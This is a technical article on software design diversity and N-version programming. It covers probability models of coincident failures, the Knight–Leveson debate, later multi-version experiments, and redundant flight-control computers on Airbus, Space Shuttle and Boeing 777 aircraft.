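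Let θA(x) be the difficulty of input x for teams using method A, and θB(x) its difficulty for teams using method B. If the teams work separately, the probability that a version written with A and a version written with B both fail on x is θA(x) × θB(x). Averaged over all inputs, this probability is **E[θA] × E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB)**.

The covariance is the average of the product of the two difficulty functions minus the product of their averages. It is positive if inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) pictures a difficulty function as a line with spikes and dips, and a negative covariance as the spikes of one line falling on the dips of the other. If A and B have the same difficulty function, the covariance is the variance of that function, and the formula reduces to Eckhardt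 and Lee's.

In the following example both methods produce versions that fail once in 1,000 inputs on average, but on different inputs.

| Kind of input | Share of use | θA | θB | θA × θB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coinciding points | 1% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00005 |
| Points in a straight line | 1% | 0 | 0.0995 | 0 |
| Average over all inputs | | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.0000005 |

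If the two versions in a mixed pair failed independently, they would both fail on one input in a million. In this pair, both fail on one input in two million, so the covariance is negative, at −0.0000005. Two versions written by method A would both fail on one input in 10,000, which is 200 times as often as the mixed pair.

The negative covariance is easily lost, though, because it requires B's versions to fail on A's hard inputs less often than they fail on average, which here means less than once in 1,000. Suppose θB were 0.01 on the coinciding points, a tenth of θA, and 0.09 on the points in a line. B's average would not change, but the mixed pair would fail ten times in a million. That is ten times the rate independence predicts, but still a tenth of the rate for two A versions. Forced diversity may therefore be well worth having in practice, even if it never gets close to independence.

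Bishop found two PODS programs with faults in similar functions that had a yes-or-no output. One function's wrong answers were always 1 and the other's were always 0, so the two could never be wrong together. Littlewood and Miller also calculated a negative correlation between failures from an experiment with deliberately planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived and see no way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real project.

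### When mixing methods is the better choice

A manager who knows neither difficulty function can still get some guidance from the model. The square (θA − θB)² is never negative, so its average is not negative either. Multiplying it out gives

E[θA × θB] ≤ ½ (E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

A mixed pair therefore fails no more often than the average of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If the manager has no reason to expect either of those pairs to be better, mixing the methods is the sensible choice. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, proved that this still holds if the two teams are not completely isolated from each other.

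The result does not justify pairing a good method with a bad one. If method B produces much less reliable programs than method A, a mixed pair may fail more often than two A versions, even if the methods are very different. But two mediocre methods with very different weaknesses may make a more reliable pair than the two best methods.

Littlewood and Miller showed that when a system needs only one correct version, spreading the versions as evenly as possible over equally good methods works best. With five versions and three methods, a 2-2-1 split is better than 3-1-1.

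They found no such simple rule for a majority vote of three versions, because mixing methods can make the vote fail more often. Take three groups of inputs, each making up 0.1% of use. Versions written by method A always fail on groups 1 and 2, those by method B on groups 2 and 3, and those by method C on groups 1 and 3. With three A versions, the vote fails on 0.2% of inputs. With one version from each method, it fails on all three groups, or 0.3% of inputs, because two of the three versions are wrong on each group. If a single correct version were enough, the mixed set would never fail. In this example, mixing does worse only when θ for each method's two hard groups is above 0.75.

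### What a project cannot learn from the models

A manager cannot tell from the formulas alone how large the variance or covariance is in a given project. Estimating θ for even one input would require collecting many versions written in the same way and running them all on that input. No company does this for a real product, and Eckhardt and Lee had to invent their distributions because they lacked data.

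The counts from Knight and Leveson's 27 versions imply that a randomly chosen pair failed together on about 13 inputs in a million. The square of the average failure rate is only 0.5 in a million, so nearly all of the coincident failures came from the variance of the difficulty function. Van der Meulen later had access to more than 2.5 million programs from an online programming contest. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, applied both models to large pools of programs written by language models, so the population of possible versions is no longer only hypothetical. But these were small contest problems, and we can infer little about a flight controller from a difficulty function measured on one of them.

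The results are also averages over the pairs of programs that a project might produce. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem allows a particular pair to have no failures in common or to fail on exactly the same inputs, so anyone who needs to know a particular system's reliability still has to test that system.

Both models also assume a fixed pattern of use. If the hard inputs became twice as common, the average and variance of θ would change even with the same programs.

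Salako recommended in a 2012 thesis that a cautious assessor use Eckhardt and Lee's assumptions, because there is no obvious way to measure how much two methods differ. That advice is cautious only if the teams work in isolation.

### A shared misreading of the specification

Both models compare a version's output with the right answer for each input. If the specification is wrong and the oracle that supplies those answers follows it, every version can be wrong without anyone recording a failure. If the oracle is right, a misreading of the specification can enter the calculation in two ways.

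The first is through people's habits. Programmers who learned from the same textbooks may independently misunderstand the same sentence in the specification. Salako and Strigini point out that this fits the original models, because it only makes θ high on the inputs the sentence covers. The teams still make their mistakes separately, and one may read the sentence correctly while another does not.

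It is worse if the misreading reaches all the teams from one source, such as an error in the specification or a mistaken clarification from the project manager. The versions are then no longer independent even on a single input. Salako and Strigini call anything of this kind a common influence, and they add a covariance for it on each input:

**Probability that both fail on x = θA(x) × θB(x) + covariance due to common influences.**

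Suppose that one project in ten receives a misleading clarification about the hard 1% of inputs, that it misleads every team, and that there are no other causes of failure. Averaged over all projects, θ on those inputs is 0.1, and a single version fails once in 1,000 inputs, as in the first example. But both versions fail in the same projects, so on the hard inputs the pair fails with probability 0.1 instead of 0.01. The covariance is the difference, 0.09. Over all inputs the pair fails once in 1,000, as often as a single version, so the second version adds no reliability. In a project that received the clarification, θ is 1 on the hard inputs, so every version fails on them, however many are written.

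Salako and Strigini also worked out when separating the teams further helps. If two teams work in the same way, replacing something they share with two separate random choices of the same kind never makes the average pair worse. For example, a manager can draw separate test inputs for each version, as Knight and Leveson did for their acceptance tests. This result does not cover dropping a shared test without replacing it, because both versions may then keep faults that the test would have caught.

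It is harder to decide whether to send clarifications to every team. Correcting a specification error for all of them removes a likely cause of failure from every version, but may also pass one team's view of the problem on to the others. Salako and Strigini give no general rule for which effect is larger. That depends on how often corrections are right and how much they reveal, which each project would have to find out for itself.

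## The dispute over the result and the later experiments, 1987 to 2008

Algirdas Avizienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, did not accept the Knight–Leveson experiment as a fair test of N-version programming. Between 1987 and 1989 they argued that Knight and Leveson had used a casual imitation of the method, and that applying it rigorously would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson replied around the beginning of 1990. They complained that the attacks had appeared only where they could not respond, and repeated that their only conclusion was that the versions did not fail independently on the problem studied.

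### Was it really N-version programming?

By the late 1980s the UCLA group used "N-version programming" to mean a controlled process, with a specification written for the purpose, rules for isolating the teams, a protocol for questions and fixed points for comparing results. If most shared faults come from vague documents and loose procedure, an experiment without these controls will find more of them than the controlled process would produce. Knight and Leveson answered that they had followed Avizienis's published definitions and the procedure of the earlier UCLA trials, including the isolation of programmers. They could fairly claim to have tested the method as its inventors first described it, but their data could not show how the later, stricter version would perform.

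Avizienis also objected to the "classroom programmers", who had worked alone on a course assignment. In UCLA's latest project, students worked in pairs, full time and for pay, during a 12-week summer break. Knight and Leveson could not see why pay or the season should change which mistakes people make. They accepted that professionals might give different results. Neither side had data on this, but Knight and Leveson thought students' mistakes could well be more random than professionals', which would make coincident failures rarer in their programs.

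Joseph complained that the students had no prescribed development method, which cast doubt on the quality of their programs. Knight and Leveson replied that they had only chosen not to require the same method of everyone, and pointed to the programs' failure rates, which were lower than any UCLA had published. Those rates refute the charge that the programs were poor, but they do not show whether a common method would have changed the mix of remaining faults. Knight and Leveson said that only a controlled comparison could settle this.

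The objection to the testing was more serious. Joseph called 200 random acceptance tests completely unacceptable for life-critical software, and Kelly argued that versions contain related faults when nobody has tested them systematically. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests only screened programs for the experiment, after the students had done their own testing. They added that every N-version trial they knew of had found related faults, however the versions were tested. They also argued that people who write tests are likely to overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

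*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability*, an analysis of another trial, with twenty versions, gives some support to both sides. System testing exposed 61 distinct faults, of which seven were similar across versions, and such faults affected as many as 14 versions. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would have caught them easily. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. Better testing can therefore remove many shared faults, as Kelly expected, but those that remain may be the hardest to find.

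Joseph's last objection was to the definition of failure. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed whenever a majority of versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. Joseph thought that a system gives a wrong result only when similar errors coincide. His view makes sense for a system with a safe state, such as a reactor protection system that shuts the reactor down when its channels disagree. Knight and Leveson were thinking of systems that have to keep working. They noted that if producing no output does not count as failing, anyone can make a program perfectly reliable by having it stop on every input.

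The distinction between coincident and similar failures hardly mattered for Knight and Leveson's own data. Kelly had suggested voting on each of the 241 outputs separately, so that versions with errors in different places could still form a correct majority on each one. Knight and Leveson redid the votes this way and got the same results as before. Each output was either true or false, so two versions that were both wrong on an output gave the same wrong answer. Apart from crashes, the failures that made the vote fail were therefore similar as well as coincident.

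### One identical pair among 82 faults

The critics' main evidence came from a 1987 project in which six UCLA teams each wrote a program for landing an aircraft automatically, using a different programming language for each version. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, only one pair of which was identical. Later testing exposed five more faults, including another identical pair, and reading the code exposed six more, all unrelated. Avizienis and Lyu presented this as a major disagreement with the Knight–Leveson result. Kelly cited the project as showing that the independence assumption can hold if developers follow best practice.

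Knight and Leveson replied that a voter compares the versions' outputs, not their faults. Suppose that two versions each have only one fault, the same one, and that it makes both fail on one input in 1,000. They then fail together on one input in 1,000, whereas independent failures would coincide on one in a million. Versions with only one identical pair among 82 faults could therefore still fail together a thousand times as often as independence would imply. Counting identical faults also misses different faults that cause failures on the same inputs, which Knight and Leveson had found in their own programs. The UCLA researchers ran their finished versions on 1,000 inputs but published no failure rates, so nobody could compare their coincident failures with the number expected by chance.

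The fault counts are also less favourable to N-version programming when split by when the faults were found. Identical faults made up 2 of the 82 removed before acceptance and 2 of the 11 found afterwards. These numbers are very small, but a higher share after acceptance is what one would expect if testing removes individual slips more readily than shared misunderstandings.

Knight and Leveson also questioned how much the six programs differed. Their specification was six pages long and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer, while UCLA's was 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, intermediate results and much of the order of calculation. If one version failed, the system could repair it by copying in the internal values of the others, so all six had to keep the same variables. The UCLA researchers themselves reported that they had overspecified part of the program. Knight and Leveson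 considered the designs practically identical. They were not surprised that the teams found few identical faults by comparing the programs, since a comparison cannot reveal a mistake that every version makes.

Even so, the UCLA group's stricter process seems to have reduced shared faults. According to Bishop, the two common faults came from an illegible passage and from a failure to act on a change to the specification, and the group altered its procedures to prevent both. Lyu then helped run a flight-control trial with the avionics company Rockwell. After one round of acceptance testing, seven of the 12 versions had no known faults. A vote among three versions failed on average about 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often if the system could also repair failed versions. After a second round, 11 of the 12 had no known faults, so faulty versions could not form a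 majority in any group of three. By then, however, a single version picked at random also had an 11 in 12 chance of having no known faults.

### The NASA experiment

Both camps took part in the next large experiment, which NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored at four universities in 1985. Dave Eckhardt led the analysis, which appeared in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, with Knight and Kelly as co-authors.

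Twenty teams of two graduate students spent ten weeks writing their own versions of a program that calculates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors. The sensors sit in pairs on the four sloping faces of a half-octahedron, and the program has to recognize which ones have failed and do without them. The original specification was faulty, and Bishop reports that the teams asked an average of 150 questions each, compared with 11 in the Rockwell trial. The versions went through 1,196 certification tests before the researchers ran them on about 921,000 inputs.

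Knight and Leveson give the average failure rate as 0.006 for one version and 0.0002 for three versions voting, and report that the data again led the researchers to reject independence. That is a thirtyfold improvement, but Bishop puts the improvement for an average group of three at only four times. Much of the difference probably comes from the state of the sensors, because the gain from voting varied widely with it. Littlewood and colleagues list the rates separately, shown here as failures per million inputs:

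| Sensors already failed | Another fails during the run | One version | Vote of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 times |
| 0 | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 times |
| 1 | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 times |
| 1 | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 times |
| 2 | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 times |
| 2 | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 times |

If the six states are given equal weight, the probability of failure is 0.006 for a single version, as in Knight and Leveson's account, but about 0.00045 for the vote, a 13-fold improvement. The failures depart most clearly from independence when no sensor fails during the run. In that state, if three average versions failed independently, the vote would fail less than once in 40 million inputs, but the real votes failed 17 or 18 times in a million.

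The groups of three also varied widely around the average. Bishop reports that between 60% and 80% of them, depending on the operating mode, masked every failure, while about 10% reduced failures by a fifth or less. As with version 22 in the Knight–Leveson experiment, one program had a large effect on the totals. One wrongly initialized variable in that program caused more than half of all the failures, and a vote can correct most of those.

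One group of faults shows how misleading it can be to count only identical ones. The program compared the four faces in pairs, making six comparisons. A bad face should disagree with the other three, which gives three disagreements with a face in common. Noise could also produce four disagreements, and Walker and Caglayan found that five versions from three universities mishandled this case:

- One version took disagreements involving several faces as a sign that the whole system had failed.
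- Another treated four, five and six disagreements alike, and also declared a system failure.
- A third treated the same cases alike but did nothing about them.
- A fourth counted each disagreement once for each face involved, and had no rule for a total of eight.
- The fifth followed up only the first disagreement it found on one particular face, and so went wrong on some patterns of four.

The five mistakes were different in the code, but several of these versions could fail together on an input with four disagreements, because none of their programmers had properly allowed for that case.

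### Voting compared with testing

None of these experiments compared voting with other uses of the same money. Shimeall and Leveson (1991), in *An empirical comparison of software fault tolerance and fault elimination*, did so with eight versions of a program. They looked for faults in five ways:

- voting among the versions;
- assertions, which are checks that programmers insert to test a program's values while it runs;
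- testing against the specification, with extra tests to exercise more of the code;
- code reading, in which a reader works out from the uncommented code what it does;
- static data-flow analysis, which traces how a program sets and uses its variables without running it.

Voting detected 123 of 270 faults, which Bishop describes as at least as good as any of the alternatives. But most of the detected faults were found by only one of the five techniques. *An experiment in software fault elimination and fault tolerance*, the thesis behind the comparison, concludes that voting cannot replace testing, and that voting on untested programs may not improve results enough for systems where reliability matters. But Knight and Leveson concluded that even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused correlated failures.

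Bishop thought that the rules of the comparison had put voting at a disadvantage. A fault counted as detected only if a correct majority outvoted the faulty version. If two wrong versions outvoted a correct one, the fault counted as undetected, even though the disagreement was a sign that something was wrong. In a rerun of the PODS reactor-protection trial, where researchers investigated every disagreement and retested the programs after each repair, comparing versions exposed 31 of 33 faults. Several versions may therefore be more useful to testers, who have time to investigate disagreements, than to a voter that must choose an answer at once.

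### Several ordinary programs or one good one

Les Hatton, a British software specialist, used the Knight–Leveson data to argue for voting. In *N-version design versus one good version* (1997), he concluded that several diverse programs are significantly superior to a single program written by the best current methods, especially where failure is expensive. He compared three ordinary versions with one version that receives all the effort. In the Knight–Leveson data, an average version fails 19 times as often as a vote of three, so the extra effort would have to make the single version 19 times more reliable to match the vote. Hatton thought that good practice improved reliability by less than that. He also expected the advantage of voting to grow as the required reliability rose.

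Popov and Strigini, in *Reliability of Diverse Systems*, called Hatton's argument an extrapolation. It combined a gain measured in one experiment with the fact that voting becomes more valuable as versions improve, provided they fail independently. Real versions do not fail independently, so improving them may raise or lower the gain from voting.

How much voting helps after better testing depends on which faults the testing removes. Suppose a shared misconception makes all three versions fail on the same 10 inputs in a million, and each version also fails on 1,000 others because of its own unrelated faults. One version then fails 1,010 times in a million and the vote about 13 times, so voting reduces failures by a factor of about 78. If better testing cuts the unrelated failures to 10 per version but leaves the misconception, one version fails 20 times and the vote 10 times, and the factor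 drops to 2. If testing reduces both kinds of failure a hundredfold, the factor rises to about 100.

Littlewood and colleagues looked for a trend in the existing data by removing the worst Knight–Leveson versions one at a time, to imitate a better development process. The gain from voting fell from 19 to 7 after four removals, then rose to 47 after nine and 92 after fifteen, which on the whole agrees with Hatton. The last figure is uncertain because, with 12 versions left, the published vote failure rate corresponds to only about four inputs on which two versions failed together.

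In the NASA data, by contrast, voting brought the smallest gains where single versions were most reliable, as the table above shows. This evidence is also indirect. The same programs ran in all six sensor states, so the higher reliability came from easier inputs, not better programming. Littlewood and colleagues admitted that neither experiment was designed for the question, and they concluded only that nobody can assume in advance that diversity will be the more cost-effective choice.

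Lui Sha reached a more definite answer in a 2001 article. According to *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), he asked how to divide a limited development budget and found that spending all of it on one reliable version is almost always better than splitting it among three versions and voting on their outputs. He and Hatton differed mainly over how much extra effort can improve the reliability of a single program, which none of the experiments so far had measured.

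### The NASA problem again, in Hong Kong

In 2002 Lyu had 34 teams at the Chinese University of Hong Kong write the NASA sensor program again, in C and from a corrected specification. Each team of four undergraduates had 12 weeks. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) ran the accepted programs on 100,000 random inputs and report in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* that 30 of the 34 never failed. The average failure rate was 0.0014, about a quarter of the NASA figure that Knight and Leveson give.

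Some mistakes appeared in both projects, 17 years apart. Eleven teams in NASA's trial and four in Hong Kong forgot to reduce the sensor readings to 12 bits. The most common fault in Hong Kong, made by 13 teams, was in the display, one of the easiest parts of the job. Acceptance testing with about 1,200 inputs removed these faults. Other mistakes, including division by zero, did not recur, and Cai and colleagues credited better teaching, the corrected specification and a more orderly procedure.

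In the final run, two versions failed together on 57 inputs, and three versions never failed together. Cai and colleagues took this as support for N-version programming, but did not compare the number of joint failures with the number expected by chance. The expected number can be calculated from their failure counts. For example, version 22 failed on 618 of 100,000 inputs and version 34 failed on 1,351, so if they failed independently, they would be expected to fail together on 618 × 1,351 / 100,000, or about 8 inputs.

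| Versions | Joint failures observed | Expected under independence |
|---|---|---|
| 22 and 34 | 25 | 8 |
| 29 and 34 | 32 | 37 |
| 22 and 29 | 0 | 17 |
| All pairs | 57 | 63 |

The total is close to what independence predicts, but the pairs are not independent. Versions 22 and 34 failed together three times as often as expected by chance, while versions 22 and 29 never did. Version 22 failed mostly when one more sensor broke down during otherwise normal operation, and version 29 failed only in exceptional states outside the six in the table above. Littlewood and Miller had shown that such negative dependence was possible, although here it arose by luck. Only four programs were faulty, and one of them had answers to particular test cases written into its code, so the result is weak evidence of what another 34 teams would produce.

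Cai and colleagues calculated far too large an improvement. They divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible groups of three and concluded that voting made failures about 15,000 times rarer. But each failing pair belongs to 32 groups, one for each possible third member, and makes the vote fail in all of them. The correct average is 57 × 32 / 5,984, or 0.30 failures in 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for a single version, so voting made failures about 460 times rarer. Their other estimate, of 900 to 20,000 times, contains the same mistake and should be roughly 30 to 650 times. The corrected gains are still far larger than those in the Knight–Leveson data.

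### Thousands of programs from an online contest

All these experiments drew on a few dozen programs at most, and often on only a handful of faulty ones. Meine van der Meulen of City University, London, found many more programs in the Online Judge, a website that Miguel Revilla ran at the University of Valladolid. The site sets programming problems, accepts solutions from anyone, and automatically marks them right or wrong. By May 2004 it had received more than 2.5 million submissions for about 1,500 problems, mostly, it seems, from university students.

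Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 programs written for a single problem. In his thesis, van der Meulen extended the work to many other problems, usually running each program on 2,500 or 10,000 inputs. He calculated how much less often a random pair of programs failed than a single program, assuming that one correct program in the pair is enough, as in a two-channel reactor protection system.

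When the programs were unreliable, their failures were close to independent, so two programs that each fail on a tenth of inputs would make a pair that fails on about a hundredth, a tenfold improvement. For reliable programs, the improvement averaged about a hundredfold. If their failures had been independent, it would have kept rising, to 1,000-fold for programs that fail once in 1,000 inputs and 10,000-fold for programs that fail once in 10,000.

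The Eckhardt–Lee formula explains this pattern. For bad programs, the square of the average failure rate is larger than the variance of the difficulty function, so independence is a reasonable approximation. For good programs, the variance is larger. The gain is the inverse of the probability that the second program fails on an input where the first has failed. A gain of 100 means that the second program fails on about one in 100 of the inputs where the first fails, however rare those inputs are.

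For a random pair of the Knight–Leveson programs, the gain was about 54-fold. A steady gain of around a hundredfold would fall between the positions in the Hatton exchange, because improving good programs would neither increase the benefit of a second program nor eliminate it. But the hundredfold figure is an average over contest problems, and a particular pair may do much better or worse.

Mixing programs in C, C++ and Pascal increased the gain further, but not by much. This fits what Bishop had found in earlier trials. Programmers made fewer faults in strongly structured languages such as Ada than in assembler, which is close to machine code, but the choice of language had little effect on faults that came from the specification or the design, such as an overlooked special case, which a programmer would probably miss in any language.

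Van der Meulen acknowledged that contest programs are unlike industrial ones. They are small, and their programmers volunteered, could give up at any time, and worked without supervision. Programmers could keep submitting corrected versions until the site accepted one, so the site's hidden tests influenced which faults remained. But the collection was large enough to measure difficulty functions directly, and researchers used it again in 2026 to compare human programmers with language models.

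### What the two sides came to agree on

Both sides eventually agreed that failures can be dependent. Kelly had joined Knight on the NASA paper. In 2005 Lyu and his colleagues counted failures as coincident whether or not the wrong outputs matched, the definition Joseph had called incorrect. Knight and Leveson had never denied that voting can improve reliability. In a 2001 review of the field, Littlewood and colleagues found clear evidence of some gain over a single version but no agreement about its size. They regarded the assumption that versions fail independently as untenable.

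Researchers also increasingly agreed that voting needs good programs to begin with. Joseph had insisted that N-version programming did not mean using low-quality versions, but in 1989 Avizienis still hoped it would reduce spending on verification. Bishop applied the voting formula to the chance that a version contains any fault, assuming the worst case, in which a three-version vote works only if at least two versions are faultless. Under that assumption, voting does not reduce the risk if half of all versions are faulty, but cuts it about thirtyfold if only one in 100 is.

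The cost of diversity remained in dispute. Littlewood and colleagues suggested thinking of diversity as insurance, because software projects vary a great deal and a company may unknowingly have produced an unusually bad program. Voting had helped most in such cases, as with version 22 in the Knight–Leveson experiment. Whether the extra versions were worth their cost depended on what the same money would have bought in testing and analysis, and Littlewood and colleagues found too little public data from real systems to say.

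## Different computers and programs in flight control

Airbus and Boeing had to design flight-control computers before researchers agreed on how much a second program improves reliability. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical orders for the actuators that move the surfaces on the wings and tail. A wrong order to the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down, can overload the structure, and losing every computer can leave the crew with hardly any control. American and European rules require any catastrophic combination of failures to be "extremely improbable", which in practice means one in a billion per flight hour, as Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris explain in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*. No practical amount of testing could show that a program is that reliable. The designers therefore built computers that disconnect themselves when their calculations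 disagree, and kept different equipment in reserve.

### A command channel and a monitor channel

An Airbus flight control computer is really two computers, traditionally in one box. The command channel calculates where a control surface should go and sends the order. The monitor channel checks it, using its own processor, memory, power supply and program. Concorde's autopilot computers already had this arrangement. Briere, Favre and Traverse (2001), in *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*, and Traverse and colleagues describe how the two channels work together:

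1. Both channels read the pilot's stick and the sensors, and each calculates an order for the surface.
2. The command channel sends its order to the actuator. The computer compares the two channels' orders, and also compares the surface's actual position with the one the monitor channel has calculated.
3. If a difference exceeds a set threshold, the computer checks whether it lasts for a set confirmation time.
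4. If it does, either channel can open relays that cut the computer's outputs. The monitor channel can also switch off a valve to put the actuator on standby.
5. The signals that mark the computer as healthy stop at the same time. Another computer, already powered and waiting, takes over almost at once, with little or no jerk of the surface.

Suppose the threshold is 1 degree and the confirmation time is a tenth of a second. If the channels read a sensor at slightly different moments during a gust, their orders may differ by 2 degrees for a hundredth of a second, and the computer stays connected. If a fault makes the command channel order 8 degrees while the monitor channel calculates 3, the surface follows the wrong order for a tenth of a second before the computer disconnects. The designers must therefore set limits wide enough to tolerate inaccurate sensors and small timing differences,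 but tight enough for the aircraft to withstand any error that stays within them.

Bishop explains that continuous control makes it easier to compare correct programs whose answers differ slightly, because the aircraft's response feeds back into both calculations and keeps them close together. Comparison is harder when a program must choose between two courses of action, because a tiny difference in input can then produce a large difference in output.

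When the two channels of an Airbus computer disagree, both stop, so there is no need to determine which one is wrong. The aircraft loses one computer if the channels calculate different wrong orders, but if they calculate the same wrong order, the actuator carries it out. Mark Joseph was therefore right that, for a single Airbus computer, a wrong result requires similar errors. However, the aircraft needs at least one computer running, so failures that produce different wrong orders still matter.

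The monitor channel can also have a fault that has no effect until the command channel fails too. To catch such faults, each computer tests itself when the aircraft powers up, which happens at least once a day. Standby computers stay switched on so that their faults can show up before the computers are needed.

Handing over control doesn't help if the next computer has the same problem. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket lost in 1996, which carried two units for measuring its motion, with identical hardware and software. When a number grew too large for the backup unit's program, the unit correctly detected the error and shut down, as its designers had intended. The active unit did the same a moment later, which left the rocket with no working unit.

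### The Space Shuttle and the Airbus A310

The Space Shuttle used off-the-shelf computers. According to Sklaroff's *Redundancy Management Technique for Space Shuttle Computers*, its designers wanted the system to detect every failed computer in flight-critical work as long as more than two were running. Four computers ran the same program, written by IBM. Comparing their outputs could expose a broken computer, but not a mistake in the program they shared.

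NASA had another company, Rockwell, write a smaller backup program to protect against such a mistake. It ran on a fifth computer of the same type and could fly the ascent and the return to Earth, but it took control only if an astronaut pressed a button. The crews never had to use it in flight.

The backup delayed the Shuttle's first launch on 10 April 1981, when it could not synchronize with the four primary computers shortly before the planned liftoff. The fault was in the primary program's start-up code, which had about a 1 in 67 chance of starting the computers slightly out of step with the timing the backup needed. All four were out of step in the same way, so they agreed with one another. Engineers restarted them, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

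The mistake here was in the software that all four copies shared, so comparing them could not reveal it, but the separately written program did. The mistake mattered mainly because the backup had to stay synchronized with the primary program. Adding a different program also adds connections between programs, which can have their own faults.

Airbus had an easier problem on the A310, which entered service in 1983. Its computers controlled only the slats and flaps, which increase lift at low speed, and the spoilers, which reduce it. Uncontrolled movement of these surfaces could be catastrophic, but losing the use of them only gave the crew more work.

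Airbus controlled the slats and flaps with two different programs on two different microprocessors, which did not run in step. According to Knight and Leveson, the system disconnected if the outputs differed by more than a threshold for longer than a set delay, and the crew then followed backup procedures to land. Swedish State Railways also used two programs to control signals and points around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

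Two programs are enough in such systems because stopping is safe. The A320 needed more because it could not do without the computers that moved all its main control surfaces.

### Two types of computer on the A320

The A320 entered service in early 1988 with two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) and three spoiler and elevator computers (SECs). Two other computers handled the rudder. The French company Thomson-CSF built the ELACs around the 68010 microprocessor, while SFENA and Aerospatiale, the French partner in Airbus, built the SECs around the 80186.

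The two types of computer, ELAC and SEC, each had different programs in their command and monitor channels, making four programs in all. Briere and colleagues remark that one would have been enough to do the job. Using different programs in the two channels reduces the chance that a programming error will move a surface the wrong way, and making the ELACs different from the SECs reduces the chance that one error will shut down every computer.

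The designers also gave the two types of computer different calculations to do. One type does the elaborate calculations for the normal mode of control. In this mode, moving the pilot's stick sideways, for example, commands a rate of roll, and the computer works out how to move the surfaces to achieve it. The computer also keeps the aircraft within limits of speed, bank and angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. The other type does only the calculations for the simpler "direct" mode, in which the surfaces move in proportion to the stick.

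This is a stronger form of diversity than writing several versions to one specification. If the designers misunderstand how stall protection should work, the mistake cannot affect a computer that has no stall protection. Bishop suggested using diversity at this higher level where possible, to guard against wrong requirements.

Within each computer, the command and monitor channels still have basically the same hardware design and follow the same functional specification. On the A320, Aerospatiale wrote the specifications in a graphical language with strictly defined symbols, and copied most of the functional specification directly into the software specification. Copying avoids translation errors, but it also passes on any mistake in the functional specification.

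### Primary and secondary computers on later Airbuses

The A330 and A340 have three primary computers with elaborate functions and two secondary computers with simpler ones, the same division as on the A320. Automatic coding, first used on the A320, produced part of the software for the A340's primary computers. The tool joined together ready-made pieces of software, one for each symbol on the specification sheets.

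To keep the programs different, programmers still wrote the secondary computers' code by hand, and the tool used separate translators for the primary computers' command and monitor channels. By the A340-600, which entered service in 2002, automatic tools produced much of the code for both types of computer. On the A380, the two types have different processors, and different tools produce their code.

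Automatic coding prevents many of the slips that separate programming teams make, which removes some of the reason for having separate teams. Mistakes in the specification remain, and a mistake in the tool can spread to every program it produces. The separate translators and tools guard against a tool's mistake reaching every program.

Traverse and colleagues give the order in which computers take over the A340-600's pitch control. Normally the first primary computer controls pitch. If it or one of its actuators fails, the second primary computer takes over, using different actuators and hydraulic supplies. Control can then pass to one secondary computer and finally to the other. One of these four is enough to fly the aircraft. Three would have met the safety targets, but airlines wanted to be able to take off with one computer out of order.

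The control method can also fall back. Three air data and inertial reference units normally supply speed, altitude and attitude. If only one is available, the computers check its data as far as possible against other sensors and warn the pilot near the limits of safe flight, but no longer enforce those limits. If none is available, control becomes direct.

As a backup to all the computers, the A320 has mechanical controls for the rudder and the adjustable horizontal tail. The A380 has an electrical system for the same purpose. These let the crew keep the aircraft in the air while they restore the computers.

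Maintaining the differences has become harder. So few companies now make electronic components that two design teams choosing independently are likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus has therefore had its teams meet and agree to choose different components, whereas Avizienis had wanted to keep teams apart so that their choices would differ.

### Why Boeing settled for one program on the 777

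The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three processing lanes. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001) describes how they agree on a command. All three lanes of a computer do the same calculation, but only one, the master, sends data to the rest of the aircraft. If a lane gives a wrong output, the other two mark it as failed.

The three computers then compare their results for each actuator and use the middle value as the command. If they calculate 4.0, 4.1 and 9.0 degrees, the command is 4.1 degrees. The results don't have to match, and a single value far from the other two is never used. An airline may fly the aircraft for ten days with two lanes out of service if they are in different computers, but for only one day with a whole computer out of service.

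The nine lanes, which Bartley calls identical, calculate the same things, but the three lanes in each computer use different processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD. *Boeing 777* (Pilgrim, 2002), a message by an engineer at the company that supplied the computers, describes one program in a restricted form of Ada running on three different processors. Different processors need different compilers, which translate the source code into machine instructions. A fault in one compiler can therefore make one lane in each computer wrong while the other two remain right, but a mistake in the source code makes all nine lanes wrong.

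Boeing had originally planned for three teams at the supplier, GEC-Avionics, to write separate programs in C, Ada and PL/M. But the teams kept asking Boeing to clarify the specification, which slowed the work until Boeing chose to have one team write a single program. This account comes from an unnamed source quoted in the Seattle Times article *Computer With Wings* (1995).

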